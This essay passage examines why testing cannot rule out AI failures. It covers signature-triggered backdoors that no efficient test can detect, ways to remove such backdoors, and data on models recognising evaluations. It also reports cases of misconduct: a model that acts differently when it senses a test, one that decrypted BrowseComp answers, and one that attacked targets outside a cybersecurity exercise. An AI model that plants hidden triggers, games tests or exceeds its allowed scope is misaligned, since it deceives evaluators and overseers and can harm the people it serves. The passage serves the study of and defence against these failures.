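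The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and others can check the signature but can't forge one. The backdoored model checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its output if it is. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

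Random testing therefore doesn't help. If one input in 10³⁰ had a valid signature, a test on a billion random inputs would have about a 1 in 10²¹ chance of including one. Ten thousand test cases without an error would show that the error rate on ordinary applications is probably below 3 in 10,000, but the error rate for bad borrowers who had paid the company would still be 100%.

The theorems don't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. Someone who could read the program might notice the part that checks signatures. The white-box theorem rules out detection by reading the program, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A later extension to arbitrary networks relies on a cryptographic tool that is still impractical.

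A model with this kind of backdoor is as accurate as the original for honest applicants, so the possibility of a backdoor is no reason to think that an ordinary output is less likely to be right. The possibility does matter when judging approvals as a group, because some of them may have gone to the company's customers.

The people in the failing setting may also be the attacker's victims. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a model to select returns for audit, without knowing that the seller has built a secret blacklist into it. If 1,000 of 100 million taxpayers are on the list, the model's overall accuracy falls by at most 0.001 percentage points. The seller knows exactly who is on the list, but testers can't measure the model's accuracy on those taxpayers separately because they have never seen it.

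Testing can thus show that a model is accurate on ordinary cases, but not that it has no failing setting. To rule out a backdoor, the bank needs evidence about how the company trained the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the company could prove it had followed an agreed procedure. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the company could plant their white-box backdoor by tampering only with those numbers. Such a proof is much harder to design if the bank is also paying for the company's expertise in choosing the procedure.

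### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a similar approach can work for backdoors, using an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers on a cycle, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y:

1. Pick a random number u.
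2. Ask the program for x + u and for y − u.
3. Ask it to add the two answers. The u cancels out, leaving x + y.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and take the most common result.

All three answers in a run are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so after 101 runs the majority answer is wrong only about 1% of the time. This holds even if an attacker chose x and y because the program fails on them, since the program only receives questions that look random.

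A related method works for models that predict a number, such as the price of a house, if the true answers are close to a weighted sum of the features. To estimate the price without asking the model about the house itself, a procedure picks two random houses whose features lie on a straight line with those of the actual house, gets the model's prices for both, and extrapolates. It repeats this several times and takes the median. More features don't require more questions, but the error can grow roughly in proportion to the number of features.

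This method gives a guarantee for each input, including one chosen by an attacker. The impossibility theorem for conformal prediction doesn't apply, because the method makes a strong assumption about the true answers. It assumes nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which the user can test. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove such results for true answers that follow linear rules, polynomials and some simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. They also show that no method of this kind can work for all data. Nobody has shown that the right answers to the questions people ask a chatbot follow any such rule.

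A more widely applicable defence is to average the model's outputs over slightly altered copies of the input. This can neutralise small adversarial changes, but an attacker who controls the model can corrupt its answers on all inputs near a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too.

### When a model recognises a test

Testers can also miss a failure that nobody planted if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Testing is then a separate setting, which produces all the test results but includes few, if any, of the cases in real use.

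Developers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, including one about blackmail, because the model had often stated that it was being tested. Anthropic wrote in the system card, quoted by Willison (2025), that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind.

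Rates have risen since then. The card for GPT-6 Astra gives figures from OpenAI's own tests and from the evaluator Apollo Research. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Tests | Evidence of awareness | Later model | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | Written reasoning | 9.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
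| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | Written reasoning | 41.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Anthropic's behavioural audits | Internal activity linked to a choice | 43% (Claude Mythos 5.2) | 32–36% |

The rows are based on different tests and measures, so they can't show which company's models are more aware. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere. Models can also be aware without showing it in their written reasoning. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized".

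A model can recognise a test and still behave much as usual. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that its awareness of being tested had only modest effects on its behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that Anthropic's card gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's choices.

In an independent experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that had a tempting shortcut, both with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but reduced it only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. Testing Fable 5.2 only with the line would have underestimated its rate without the line by a factor of about five. The comparison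 comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Knowing how often a model recognises tests is therefore not enough to tell whether its score should be adjusted up or down.

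When a model recognises a test, this can also distort measures of its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted the test's answers. Its correct answers in those cases are not evidence that it can find such information.

### What real use can add

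The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the less its test results show about how it behaves when it doesn't. Suppose a model fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, and only when it doesn't recognise the test. If it recognised the test in half the runs, it failed in 10 of the other 500, or 2%. If it recognised the test in 95% of runs, it failed in 10 of the other 50, or 20%. If it had recognised the test in every run, it would never have failed, and the results would not show how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test.

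Models can also mistake real use for a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises, and in 60 of 499 runs it attacked targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacks such targets only when it correctly suspects a simulation, the result overstates the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then went beyond their task.

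Testing models on real past tasks avoids part of the problem. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past use, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra continue from there with simulated tools. An automated monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission. It flagged 34 of Astra's continuations (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). When OpenAI left out cases where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

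The simulation was fairly realistic. Another model, asked to pick the real continuation from a pair, chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated cases, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. OpenAI also warns that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside users, so a company with other kinds of work would need its own records.

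Monitoring a model after release removes the difference between test and use, because it checks real cases. It can also show how often people attack the model, which Vandenburgh's argument requires. But it can't reveal a backdoor that nobody has used yet, and very rare failures may take a long time to appear. The monitor flagged none of Astra's 54,218 continuations as part of a broader harmful plan. Even if it would have caught every such case, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 18,000, or 55 cases a day in a service that handles a million similar tasks a day.
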